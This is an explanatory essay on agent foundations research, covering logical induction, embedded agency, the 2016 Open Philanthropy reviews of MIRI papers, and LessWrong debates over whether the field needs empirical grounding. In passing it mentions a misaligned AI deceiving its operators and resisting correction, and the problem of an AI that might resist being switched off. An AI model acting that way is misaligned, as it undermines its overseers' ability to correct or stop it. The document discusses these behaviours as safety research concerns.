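# The demand that agent foundations be more empirically grounded, and the objection that the demand is meaningless

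## What agent foundations studies and how its results are checked

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that tries to define what an agent is, using mathematics and conceptual analysis. An agent is roughly anything that has goals and acts to achieve them, whether a person, an animal or a program. Researchers in the field want definitions and theorems that hold for agents in general, so that developers of powerful AI systems can predict how those systems may behave. Critics have long asked the field for experiments, predictions or other results that outsiders can check. In June 2026, Fernand0, a user of the online forum LessWrong, replied that this request is meaningless, because either a theory of agency can stand on its own, as the theory of computation does, or the field has no subject.

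Agent foundations is usually contrasted with prosaic alignment, which tries to make AI safe by studying and training the kinds of system that exist today. "Prosaic" refers to the possibility that powerful AI will come from known techniques, without any new idea about the nature of intelligence. If it does, researchers can start on the safety problem now with the systems they have. The index page *Agent Foundations* on the forum LessWrong describes a similar split between people who think safety requires resolving basic confusions about agents and people who prefer prosaic approaches.

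The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, gave agent foundations its first agenda. MIRI's page presenting the agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argues that because little is known about how people will design smarter-than-human systems, researchers should develop concepts and theory likely to be useful whatever the design. The agenda's introduction, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda link*, warns that a system whose goals conflict with human interests would have incentives to deceive its operators and resist their attempts to change or debug it.

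Alex Altair, an independent researcher, argues in *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023) that theory is unusually important for powerful AI. In most sciences people learn from experiments and prototypes, but with powerful AI there may be only one chance to build something safe. Altair's models are Newton's *Principia* and the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a simple abstract machine can carry out any definite procedure. Altair aims to use proofs to understand how systems behave, not to prove that an AI is safe, and thinks that one more person would do more good by slowing AI development than by joining the field. Altair's argument gives a reason to want a theory of agency, but it does not show that there is one to find.

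### Agents inside the world they act on

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) introduces the field's questions through two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it through a screen, acts on it through a controller, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself, since he is not in it. Emmy plays real life. She is part of the world she is trying to change and smaller than it, and her own parts are ordinary pieces of that world, open to damage and improvement. For Alexei a good theory exists. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, and it sits outside its environment just as Alexei does. For Emmy there is nothing comparable, and Demski and Garrabrant sort what is missing into four problem areas,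 which they regard as sides of a single problem:

- *Decision theory* asks what it means to choose the best action when the choice is itself a fact about the world and the alternatives will never happen.
- *Embedded world-models* asks how an agent can form good beliefs about a world too large to fit inside it.
- *Robust delegation* asks how an agent can create a more intelligent successor, or become one, and be sure that the successor will serve the original goals.
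- *Subsystem alignment* asks how an agent can search for solutions to its problems without producing inner parts that work toward goals of their own.

### An example: logical induction

Logical uncertainty is one of the open problems under embedded world-models, and a result on it from 2016 is a fair example of the field's work. Suppose someone asks whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Observation won't help, but anyone with enough time can calculate the answer. Before doing so, a sensible person might put the chance at one in ten. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016) that standard probability theory forbids this. One of its rules says that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so "1+1=2" implies it, and an ideal reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. The theory describes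 reasoners who have already drawn every consequence of what they know, which no person or computer has done.

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the ideal reasoner with a market. They take a formal language, such as the language of the standard axioms of arithmetic, and give every sentence in it a price between 0 and 1 on days 1, 2, 3 and so on. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a 75% degree of belief on that day. The sentences include open conjectures, claims about what a given program will output, and claims about the market's own prices. A theorem prover runs alongside the market and publishes a growing list of proved sentences. For example, it might publish on day $n$ every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

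A trader is a program that receives the history of prices each day and returns orders to buy and sell. It is efficiently computable if the time it needs to produce its strategy for day $n$ grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Suppose the market always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover prints "1+1=2" on day $t$, the trader has risked at most $50t$ cents by then. From then on, every share is certain to be worth a dollar, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. The trader is said to exploit the market because its possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are not.

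In symbols, a trader making the trades $T_1, T_2, \ldots$ exploits the market if the set

$$\left\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ consistent with what is proved by day } n \right\}$$

is bounded below but not above. Here $\mathbb{W}$ is a way of labelling all sentences true or false that does not contradict, by elementary logic, anything on the prover's list so far, and $\mathbb{W}(\ldots)$ is what the trader's cash and shares are worth under that labelling. A trader can do well by this measure without knowing which sentences are true. Take two sentences that the axioms can neither prove nor refute, although they do prove that at least one of the two holds. At 20 cents and 30 cents a share, ten shares of each cost five dollars. Once the prover prints "one or the other", the bundle is worth at least ten dollars under every labelling that remains.

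A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. The criterion adapts an old argument for probability theory, that a rational person's betting odds should not let a bookmaker guarantee a profit (a "Dutch book"), but it counts only bookmakers who can calculate their bets quickly. Polynomial time is a convenient meaning for "quickly", and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter treatment, notes that the definition does not depend on this choice.

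The main theorem says that for any theorem prover of this kind there is a computable sequence of prices that meets the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove it by giving the algorithm:

1. List all efficiently computable traders.
2. Give each one a set of fixed budgets, and scale down its trades whenever it might overspend.
3. Add all the budgeted traders together, with smaller and smaller weights down the list, to make one composite trader. If any single trader could exploit the market, the composite could too.
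4. On each day $n$, search for prices at which the composite trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The daily gains then add up to less than one dollar over all time, so the composite trader does not exploit the market. Therefore, no efficiently computable trader does either.

The search could fail if traders' orders could jump as prices change. One example is the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". It is true and worth buying at any price below 50 cents, and false and worth selling at 50 cents or more. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, the market would not clear at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to vary continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

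The criterion implies that the prices have many desirable properties. Each is proved by assuming that the prices lack the property and describing a quick trader that would profit from the lack. If the price of a sentence kept swinging forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high each time, so prices must settle. In the limit they form a consistent probability distribution, with every theorem at 1. If a fast program generates a sequence of theorems, their prices approach 1 about as fast as the program can write them down, however long the proofs are. MIRI's announcement of the result, *New paper* (2016), compares this to learning to trust a mathematician such as Ramanujan, whose conjectures are hard to prove but keep turning out to be true. For digits of π that are too hard to predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents.

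The algorithm is too slow to use in practice. Each day it searches by brute force through possible lists of prices, checking each against every combination of truth values for the sentences the composite trader deals in, and the number of combinations doubles with each added sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal". They also prove that, for any market that meets the criterion, no computable rule can give the number of days one must wait for the price of a theorem to pass, say, 99 cents. Such a rule would provide a general method for deciding what is provable, and logicians have shown that there is none. They compare their work to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which no computer can run, but whose central idea of consulting many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in statistics and machine learning. Whether a cut-down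 logical inductor would work well in some limited domain was an empirical question in 2016, which they left for others to test.

### What the proof settles

A reader who doubts the theorem can check it fully by going through the definitions and lemmas line by line, without a laboratory or an AI system. MIRI invited this kind of check in its announcement, warning that a work this large surely still contained mistakes and giving an address where readers could report them.

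The evidence that the criterion is a good account of reasoning under logical uncertainty is less conclusive. Garrabrant and colleagues point to its resemblance to the Dutch book argument and to the number of properties that follow from a single definition. Philosophers and computer scientists had proposed many of these properties separately, some as early as 1950. MIRI reports that its own earlier algorithms for two of them had seemed incompatible, so it counts in the criterion's favour that it implies both. Still, Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that the criterion captures "a portion" of good reasoning. For example, a logical inductor cannot direct its effort to a particular conjecture that somebody wants to know about.

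The proof doesn't establish whether any real AI system reasons like a logical inductor, and the form of the criterion makes this hard to find out. Exploiting the market means making unlimited profit over unlimited time. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a market that meets the criterion will still meet it if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. A system could therefore give absurd answers for a million days and still qualify, and no finite record of its answers could show whether it passes or fails. To compare the theory with a trained neural network, someone would first have to add a claim about how fast the prices should improve, because the theorem doesn't include one.

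Definitions also need checking, which a proof cannot do. Altair keeps a list of examples (a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle cap that keeps water in, biological evolution, humans) and asks whether a proposed definition of "optimisation" or "agent" makes sense of each. Altair also tries to convince other people that a concept is sound, and takes eventual failure as a sign that it may not be. Altair thinks that theories of agency could make predictions but is unsure what experiments would add, and says that running them now would be a way of ticking off a scientific virtue.

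Researchers call the field *pre-paradigmatic*, a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, because it has not yet agreed on its basic concepts, problems or standards of success. Mechanics has such agreement, and its students all learn the same laws and practise on the same standard problems, such as the pendulum. In agent foundations, two researchers can accept the same theorem about optimisation but disagree about whether it uses the right definition of optimisation, and therefore about whether the theorem is progress. Altair describes the field as one of several attempts to find a paradigm for AI alignment. The label applies equally well to a young science and to a field whose subject does not exist.

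### Who has done the work

MIRI announced its agenda, along with six supporting papers, on 23 December 2014 (*Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). Soares and Fallenstein, who wrote the agenda, divided the work into designing highly reliable agents, making designs tolerate errors, and specifying values. Logical uncertainty had its own section under the first heading. MIRI added "agent foundations" to the title in July 2016 to distinguish the agenda from another it planned to pursue in parallel. *Logical Induction* followed that September, and the full text of *Embedded Agency* appeared on LessWrong in November 2018.

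Since then the work has spread across several small groups and independent researchers. LessWrong's index page lists their announcements by date. Tamsin Leake announced Orthogonal, an organisation for agent foundations, on 19 April 2023. On the same day Vanessa Kosoy published a status report on the "learning-theoretic agenda", which builds a theory of agents on the mathematics of learning. Demski announced a departure from MIRI in August 2024. In September Altair advertised a fellowship in agent foundations, and by February 2025 was inviting people to talks by the fellows of a group called Dovetail. Calls went out for meetings on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 and 2026, and ILIAD, another conference in the area, published its proceedings in April 2025.

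Dovetail was still advertising talks by its fellows in January 2026. AIXI Labs, named after Hutter's model, was announced on 22 July. Kosoy published three papers on sequence prediction between April and September. On 2 September, Ashe Vazquez Nuñez began a series of posts on where research should go after logical induction, almost exactly ten years after the original paper.

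## What critics ask for when they ask for empirical grounding

Critics who say that agent foundations needs empirical grounding have asked for at least five different things, and a researcher could supply one without supplying the others.

1. Make predictions about existing systems that could turn out wrong. Nate Showell, a commenter on LessWrong, asked for these in 2025. A prediction published before anyone took the measurement would meet the request, even if it then failed.
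2. Choose definitions and assumptions by observing real agents. An anonymous commenter in the same discussion wanted researchers to find out in which respects people and AI models behave like agents at all. To meet this request, researchers would have to point to a definition that they kept, changed or dropped because of what they saw.
3. Apply the existing mathematics to current models. Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked for cases of this in 2017 and found none. One case in which a formal theory of reasoning explained or fixed a fault in a working AI system would be a start.
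4. Build something that works. A computer scientist in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) asked for a piece of software whose benefits an ordinary expert programmer could see.
5. Produce intermediate results that outsiders can judge. Open Philanthropy needed such results in 2016 to decide how much money to give MIRI. MIRI would have met the request if competent people with no stake in the work had read it and agreed that it was progress.

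Predictions, better-chosen definitions and applications to current models all require someone to look at a real system. Some critics ask instead for a result that outsiders can judge, and a proof that impressed enough mathematicians could meet that request without anyone looking at a real system.

### The 2016 reviews

Open Philanthropy found MIRI hard to assess because its work fell between academic subfields and few people had the background to evaluate it. It asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and one graduate student divided the reviewing among themselves. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. MIRI had not yet written up logical induction, one of the five results, so only Dewey and Christiano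 reviewed it. Open Philanthropy then published anonymised reviews of the three finished papers.

Reviewers liked Fallenstein and Kumar's *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015) best. It deals with a program that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Gödel showed that a consistent logical system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot simply rely on any proof that a successor with the same logic would accept. Their method lets the program approve a chain of successors of some fixed length, though a longer chain needs a stronger assumption about the existence of very large infinite sets. They implemented it in HOL, a logic that programmers use for computer-checked proofs.

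The external reviewer thought that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project, and called the result an important milestone. But the paper used self-updating software only as motivation, and nobody had built any. The reviewer warned that the method could fail at scale in ways that were hard to foresee, and thought the next project should be a case study with a specific program.

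Open Philanthropy also asked its advisers how promising each paper was compared with other approaches to safe AI. One rated the HOL paper "Fairly typical" and another "Less promising than usual". Both doubted that Gödel's obstacle would trouble real AI systems, which they expected to reason with probabilities and rules of thumb and to use formal proof only where it helped. Still, the adviser who gave the higher rating found the paper's assumptions about future AI only moderately less plausible than those of some other AI safety work. The adviser thought the case for the paper's relevance was significantly stronger if those assumptions were granted.

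The other two papers, both from 2016, were *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. They contain the two algorithms for logical uncertainty that had seemed incompatible until logical induction combined their advantages. The advisers placed both papers between "No special claim to relevance" and "Less promising than usual".

Reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* wanted different things. An external reviewer saw no reason why real decision makers' estimates should have the properties that the paper defines, or why those properties would help anyone make decisions. The same reviewer noted that the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential and that a user who stopped it early would have no idea how close its answer was to the final one. Another external reviewer asked for natural examples in which the new algorithm gives sensible probabilities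 and older ones do not. Someone could work out such examples with pencil and paper, without running an experiment.

An adviser went further and recommended studying a real system, such as AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that estimates its chance of winning from each position. If AlphaGo can win from position B, and can move from A to B, it should rate A as winning too. The adviser expected that someone who studied AlphaGo could easily show how this kind of consistency improves with more search and training, and that the result would be stronger than MIRI's.

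The adviser preferred to ask whether a given system behaves reasonably now, and thought that behaviour in the limit was the wrong thing to worry about. Researchers had found, for instance, that Q-learning, a common method for training systems by reward, overestimates how good situations are, and they devised a corrected version, double Q-learning, that performed better. A similar fault in a system that reasons could produce overconfidence. The adviser also pointed out that a system can miss many patterns and still be safe if it is suitably uncertain, but that a system can meet MIRI's definition and still assign certainty to something it has not proved, as long as it would correct the mistake given more computing time.

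One external reviewer of the paper about delays found gaps in the proof of a lemma that the main theorem depends on, but suspected that the proof could be repaired. Jessica Taylor, a coauthor, then published clarifications that supplied missing steps. This ordinary mathematical check worked, but it left open whether the theorem was worth proving. A second external reviewer thought that a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two, and that MIRI should model delays more realistically and look for efficient algorithms.

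### Soares's reply

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, answered the reviewers point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). He accepted many of the criticisms, including nearly all of the second external review of the paper on delays, but rejected some of the standards behind them.

A working product was one of those standards. Soares wrote that building practical AI out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal" of the HOL paper. MIRI hoped to nudge people who verify software towards tools that could handle programs that change themselves. Kumar was leading a follow-on project, which was going slowly because HOL needed development. MIRI was not looking for fast algorithms either. Soares regarded a method that takes doubly exponential time as progress, because the existing ideal methods for learning from evidence,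 such as Solomonoff's, cannot run on any computer.

Soares agreed that the lack of natural examples was a weakness of *Inductive Coherence*, and supplied an example. The standard axioms of arithmetic include infinitely many axioms of induction. Some earlier methods treat these axioms as independent, so the probability that they are all true is zero. A reasoner that gives its axioms zero probability cannot reason from them. The new algorithm gives a positive probability to all of them being true. The example partly meets the reviewer's request, but it would mean little to someone who cares about AI systems and not about logic.

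Soares agreed that research like the work on double Q-learning was valuable, but he expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. He traced the disagreement to two other questions, which better papers would not have answered: whether a dedicated group could shift how the whole field builds AI, and whether the field needed to shift towards systems whose reasoning people understand in principle. Soares thought that making advanced AI safe without such understanding would be very hard.

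Soares also explained that outsiders had trouble judging the work because MIRI chooses its problems partly by mathematical intuition, which is hard to pass on. He hoped that MIRI's record of solving problems, or failing to, would later allow a more objective judgement. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued before the reviews that progress in AI safety consists mainly of clearer concepts. His example was the problem of designing an AI that does not care whether anyone presses its off switch. An early proposal by Stuart Armstrong failed, but people who knew of it could see that the problem was open. Yudkowsky expected the ideas that end up in safe AI systems to be so simple that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that," which would mean that reviewers who look for difficult mathematics reward the wrong work.

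Before the reviews came in, Soares wrote that "meh" was the most likely external verdict on each of the three papers, with a probability between 57% and 65%. His predictions about the details were less accurate. He gave the HOL paper only a 10% chance of a good external review, and it received one. He also said that he would be quite surprised by serious technical flaws.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that MIRI had predicted lukewarm reviews whether or not it was making real progress. If MIRI was right, the reviews were poor evidence of its progress, but Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to them beyond the conversations it was already having. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared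 with other research it might fund. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 for one year, having considered $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as the largest it had received.

### Dewey's search for a precedent

In 2017, Dewey published a fuller assessment of "highly reliable agent design", the part of MIRI's agenda that includes logical uncertainty and decision theory. As Dewey understood it, this research aims at a complete description of good reasoning, derived from axioms that people accept because the axioms or their consequences are desirable.

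Dewey found the general case for the research reasonable. If developers cannot say how an advanced AI system should reason, they will probably make many design mistakes, and for some systems even a small mistake could be catastrophic and impossible to correct. Basic science has a good record of reducing this kind of ignorance. But Dewey could not find any case where someone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix its problems, or to design a system that avoided them. AIXI and Solomonoff's theory of prediction were the closest work he found, and neither seemed to have been used this way. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI inspired them, which he counted as much weaker support.

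Dewey gave several possible reasons for the gap. Approximating an ideal reasoner might take too much computing time or lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. The theory's concepts might also be the wrong ones for real systems. Someone could describe a neural network that learns to predict its next input as a rough version of Solomonoff's ideal predictor, yet learn nothing from the description about how the network works or when it fails. So it is easier to apply the mathematics to a current model than to use it to predict something about the model. Dewey wanted useful applications, and said that attempts at them would be very informative and were the most likely thing to raise his opinion of the research.

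Dewey's other main reservation was that few AI researchers had become advocates of the work, although some supported other parts of MIRI's programme. He took this as evidence against the work, but he did not draw the same conclusion about MIRI's decision theory, which had also won few advocates among professional philosophers. A few philosophers he trusted thought the decision theory was a significant advance, and he blamed social barriers and poor communication for its lack of advocates. He was less willing to give that explanation for AI researchers, because the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and had praised the HOL paper, which suggested that they were not simply dismissing an unfamiliar group.

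Dewey estimated that a mature version of the research, taken by itself, had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10% because he thought it was more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He still wanted to fund some of the work, and thought MIRI was about the right size to keep producing evidence on whether its theory would ever apply.

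Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that the field already used. He thought the basic theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better models for MIRI's ambitions. He said that Bayesian probability helps in modern machine learning, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help similarly.

Dewey then asked for an example of a foreseeable failure that the research would address. Soares named several kinds, such as an AI whose objective matches its designers' intentions while it is weak and diverges from them as it becomes more capable. But he said that there is usually no simple match between an open problem and a failure. He expected a better understanding of counterfactual reasoning, for example, to help with many failures at once. If he is right, Dewey's request is hard to meet, because nobody can take one fault in a current system and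 say which part of the theory should have prevented it.

### The exchange under Altair's post

In August 2025 Altair published a post explaining agent foundations and said he found it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to his work. An anonymous commenter, who described themselves as an outsider to AI safety, replied that experiments show whether a mathematical framework corresponds to anything real. The commenter argued that most mathematics never finds a practical use, however elegant it is, and that people remember the exceptions.

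The most specific complaint was about Altair's view that the field has enough data about agents and lacks only understanding. The commenter wrote that people seem to act as agents in some respects but not others, and that the same may be true of the AI models that matter for safety. Finding out in which respects they do is perhaps the most important thing a theory of agency could do, and it requires observation. The commenter doubted that anyone knew how far the standard arguments for treating agents as maximisers of a single consistent goal apply to real agents, and pointed out that people are available for study and experiments on current AI models are cheap.

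Altair answered that the commenter had read too much into the word "experiments". He meant things like running code in PyTorch, a common toolkit for machine learning, and did not mean every kind of contact with reality. When he formulates conjectures he worries constantly about whether the assumptions match the world. Once he has a theory that makes strong claims, he intends to work out how to apply it. He did not have one yet, after a little over three years, and would not be surprised if it took a few more. (Another commenter defended theory by its record in the history of science, and the two critics of each other's examples did not agree.)

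Altair partly meets the request about definitions, since he already tests his against examples such as bottle caps and evolution. But he chooses familiar examples and judges them himself, whereas the anonymous commenter wanted measurements that could surprise Altair.

Showell compared the field to string theory, which describes physics at energies that no experiment can reach. In Showell's view, agent foundations likewise puts itself beyond testing by reasoning about idealised superintelligent systems, and mainly fits its models to people and current AI after the fact. Altair called this a misconception and said he wants a general theory of agency that can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell replied that the complaint was about the field's method, not its aim, and asked to see any predictions that Altair's work could already make. Altair said that most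 researchers he knew of did not use that method either, but he offered no prediction. Another researcher in the thread predicted that a language model would approximate Solomonoff's ideal predictor reasonably well without being trained to do so.

Altair and Showell agree that a theory of agency should eventually make predictions that could fail, but they disagree about what to conclude from the lack of any so far. Showell sees the long failure to connect the theory with real systems as a reason to doubt that it is relevant to them, while Altair thinks the theory is not yet developed enough to make predictions. Showell can hold Altair to his estimate of a few more years, but Altair did not say what result, or lack of one, would lead him to give up.

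### Continental philosophy and the Tokyo questions

A 2026 LessWrong post compared agent foundations with continental philosophy, particularly the work of Jacques Lacan, a French psychoanalyst who set out his theories in invented symbols that look like algebra. The author had begun researching the alignment of superintelligence within the past year and found that much of the field's writing argues through metaphors, so readers cannot trace the assumptions behind a claim. The author granted that "Theory does not require strictly empirical work", but objected to building one theory on another without saying how either relates to the world.

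One example is Andrew Critch's series on "boundaries", which starts from everyday cases such as an employee who keeps work out of private life. Critch later defines a boundary using a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which all influence between a system and its surroundings must pass. The critic liked the concept but worried that the mathematics gave it unwarranted precision.

Commenters objected that the post accused the field of being both too loose and too formal, and one listed researchers whose work is explicit about its problems and methods. Both accusations can be true, because a definition may be exact even if nobody has explained why it is the right definition of a boundary. In the comments, the author asked for explicit assumptions, ideally a set of axioms behind each theory. A researcher could supply these without observing anything. *Logical Induction* does this for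 its theorem, but it does not state how the theorem bears on AI systems that people might build. The author said the post was not a critique of agent foundations as such. Another commenter defended abstract work by arguing that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that does not exist.

A different commenter, who had once lectured on agent foundations at a university in Tokyo, took up the matter of current models. The lecture's last part had the title "Does any of this matter?" If the field's theories apply to every agent, the commenter reasoned, researchers should be able to ask questions like these:

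- Does ChatGPT use logical induction, or functional decision theory, when it computes its next word? (Functional decision theory tells an agent to choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that the procedure runs.)
- Is Gemini an infra-Bayesian reasoner, meaning one that holds a whole set of probability distributions where a Bayesian holds one, and plans for the worst of them?
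- Does Claude contain "natural abstractions", concepts that the structure of the world would lead many different minds to form?
- Which "shards", or separate motivations tied to particular situations, appeared while Meta trained its LLaMA models, and can researchers find them by examining the models' internal workings?

The commenter knew of papers that gave language models decision problems and recorded the answers, but said that nobody needs a mathematical theory of agency to do that. Trying to answer the harder questions would be worthwhile even if it failed, because researchers would then learn why the mathematics does not help with real systems. In reply, someone suggested starting with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, believing that its design and training methods were public.

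Even with access to the model, a researcher who wanted to test ChatGPT for logical induction would first have to supply the rate of improvement that the theorem leaves out. To test Gemini, the researcher would have to specify which quantities inside the model, or which patterns in its choices, represent the set of probability distributions. Unless the researcher specifies this in advance, almost any behaviour could be interpreted as fitting the theory.

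## The argument that there is no middle position, and whether it succeeds

Several of these critics think agent foundations (AF) is a real field that needs more contact with observation, and they do not want people to give it up. Fernand0's LessWrong post "'AF needs empirical grounding' is a meaningless valley of compromise" argues that this middle position makes no sense. The post is part of the series *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations* and appeared around 12 June 2026. Three days later it had only 8 points and 2 comments, but it puts the case against the compromise more directly than Altair or Soares did.

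### The steps of the argument

1. Prosaic alignment is empirical. Agent foundations is the opposite, an attempt to understand agency conceptually, or *a priori*, which means without relying on observation. Fernand0 wants to stop the meanings of the two names from drifting.
2. A project does not become legitimate because someone has given it a name. The task may be well defined or ill defined. If it is well defined, success would produce a self-contained network of concepts and proofs, like the theory of computability. The network could include proofs that some meaningful problems have no solution.
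3. If the task is ill defined, there are several possible reasons.
   - It may point at nothing, like the task of proving mathematically that the Christian God exists.
   - It may mix up pieces of other tasks. Fernand0 imagines someone in the early 1800s trying to explain "blueness" in lapis lazuli, in the sky and in German Romantic poetry, where blue is a metaphor for death.
   - It may make sense only inside a wider framework. Some researchers base their concept of an agent on the Free Energy Principle, a theory from neuroscience on which living things act to keep their sensations predictable. If they changed their understanding of the principle, they would have to change their concept of an agent too.
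4. The textbooks of the future will either present a self-contained theory of agency or they won't.
5. If such a theory is possible, it needs no empirical grounding. If it is not, there is no coherent field to ground, and people should direct their empirical work at whatever remains once they have dropped the misleading idea.
6. Therefore "agent foundations needs more empirical grounding" is not a meaningful position.

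Fernand0 calls the compromise meaningless, not agent foundations itself. He thinks the field's current sprawl of posts and papers might grow into a paradigm or might fail. Its task might refer to nothing, but that is only one of the ways he thinks it could fail, and he says there may be others he has not listed.

He also concedes that implementing the theory's results, or working out which parts of it deserve more effort, could be valuable. But he considers this work separate from the theory, just as building a computer adds nothing to computability theory. He allows that a general theory of agents might exist and still contain too little to make AI safe. The abstract idea of evolution is similarly of little use until someone applies it to the particular conditions of life on Earth.

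In a note, Fernand0 points out that anyone who works on agent foundations has to assume that the concept of agency keeps enough "meat" when one strips away every particular kind of agent. The concept of number does, since mathematicians can prove a great deal about the number five without asking "five of what?", but there is very little to prove about houses in general.

### Alice and Bob

In a companion post, "Bunk in AF", Fernand0 criticizes a short argument for the middle position. Its conclusion is that agent foundations needs more empirical grounding, and one of its premises is that some of the "bunk" in the field would become more valuable with more grounding. He imagines one reader, Alice, who thinks agent foundations can exist as a non-empirical field, and another, Bob, who thinks there is really no such field.

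Alice and Bob both accept the premises, but for incompatible reasons. They agree that the field contains bunk. Bob counts this against the field, while Alice expects failed attempts in a pre-paradigmatic field and sees them as a sign that people are trying. They also agree that grounding would improve some of it. Bob means that researchers could save the valuable part by making it empirical. Alice means that some of the bunk never belonged in agent foundations and could become good empirical work if people stopped presenting it as a theory of agency, though she isn't especially interested in what happens to it then. Both reject the conclusion. Fernand0 contrasts the premises with "scissor statements", which provoke as much disagreement as possible. These premises attract agreement instead, and he warns against taking that agreement at face value.

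The warning is fair, because "empirical grounding" covers at least five requests, and two people can endorse the phrase while wanting different things. But Alice and Bob have both made up their minds about whether the field is possible. Suppose a third reader, Carol, does not know whether a general theory of agency exists or, if it does, which of the current attempts comes closest. Carol can accept the premises and the conclusion without confusion. She wants observations because they might help her decide.

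Alice saves the field by filtering out the bunk, but Fernand0 does not explain how she recognises it. Checking the proofs won't be enough, because a researcher can prove theorems from a definition that has nothing to do with agents. If observing real agents would help Alice tell good definitions from bad ones, observation would be useful to her well before her theory is finished.

### What the definition decides

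If agent foundations is a priori by definition, then asking it to become more empirical is contradictory, and Fernand0 hardly needs the rest of his argument. But the definition doesn't determine how researchers should spend their time. A critic could accept Fernand0's definition and still make a clear claim, which could be true or false, that people who want a general theory of agency should spend more time observing real agents.

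The definition conflates what researchers study with how they study it. Prosaic alignment deals with present systems by observation, and agent foundations, as Fernand0 defines it, deals with agents in general without observation. But a mathematician can also prove theorems about the kind of neural network companies train today without running one, and a scientist can measure people, animals and AI models to find out what they have in common as agents. The anonymous commenter under Altair's post wanted something like the scientist's work, and Fernand0 has no name for it.

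He has a reason to be strict. If all research about agents counted as agent foundations, the name would be uninformative. But the strict definition fits the field's members badly. Altair checks his definitions against facts about bottle caps and biological evolution, which he learned without running an experiment. If this counts as a priori work, researchers can use a good deal of observation and stay within the field. Otherwise, Altair is working outside the field, even though he is one of its most committed defenders.

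### Between a theory and no theory

The claim about future textbooks has the form "A or not A", so nobody can dispute it. Fernand0 then treats "not A" as if it meant that there was no coherent field, and his own examples do not all bear this out. (Textbooks might also lack the theory simply because everyone gave up too early.)

Fernand0's options already include a middle position, in which agency makes sense only inside a wider framework. If the Free Energy Principle were right, made testable claims about the world, and contained a precise concept of an agent, researchers could state definitions, prove theorems from them, and use the results to predict what an AI system would do. They would also have to revise the definitions if experiments forced a change in the principle. Fernand0 counts this as a case in which the task of agent foundations was ill-defined, because the theory is not self-contained.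 To many critics it would look like what they had asked for, a theory of agency that can be tested against evidence.

His example of blueness also helps the critics. Lapis lazuli is blue because of sulphur in its crystals, and the sky is blue because air scatters short wavelengths of light more than long ones. People discovered that these blues have little in common by studying minerals and light, and could not have done so by reflecting on the word "blue". If "agency" is a confused idea of the same sort, then studying people, animals and AI models is a likely way to find out. So observation is useful on either side of Fernand0's dilemma. If a general theory exists, observation can help researchers choose between candidates, and if it doesn't, observation can help show that the question was confused.

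In *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, Fernand0 looks for a way to settle the matter by thought alone. His model is Kant's attack on proofs of God's existence. Kant held that there are only three relevant concepts of God, each defined at a different distance from the facts of our universe, and that none has enough content to support a proof. Someone might do the same for agency by listing every level of abstraction at which it could be defined and showing that the definition at each level is too poor to yield the theory. Fernand0 thinks that people now abandon the task merely because they fail at it, and that a principled refutation would be better. He has not carried out the plan, and he marks the post as incoherent while he revises it. Until someone carries out the plan, nobody can tell by thought alone which side of the either-or is true.

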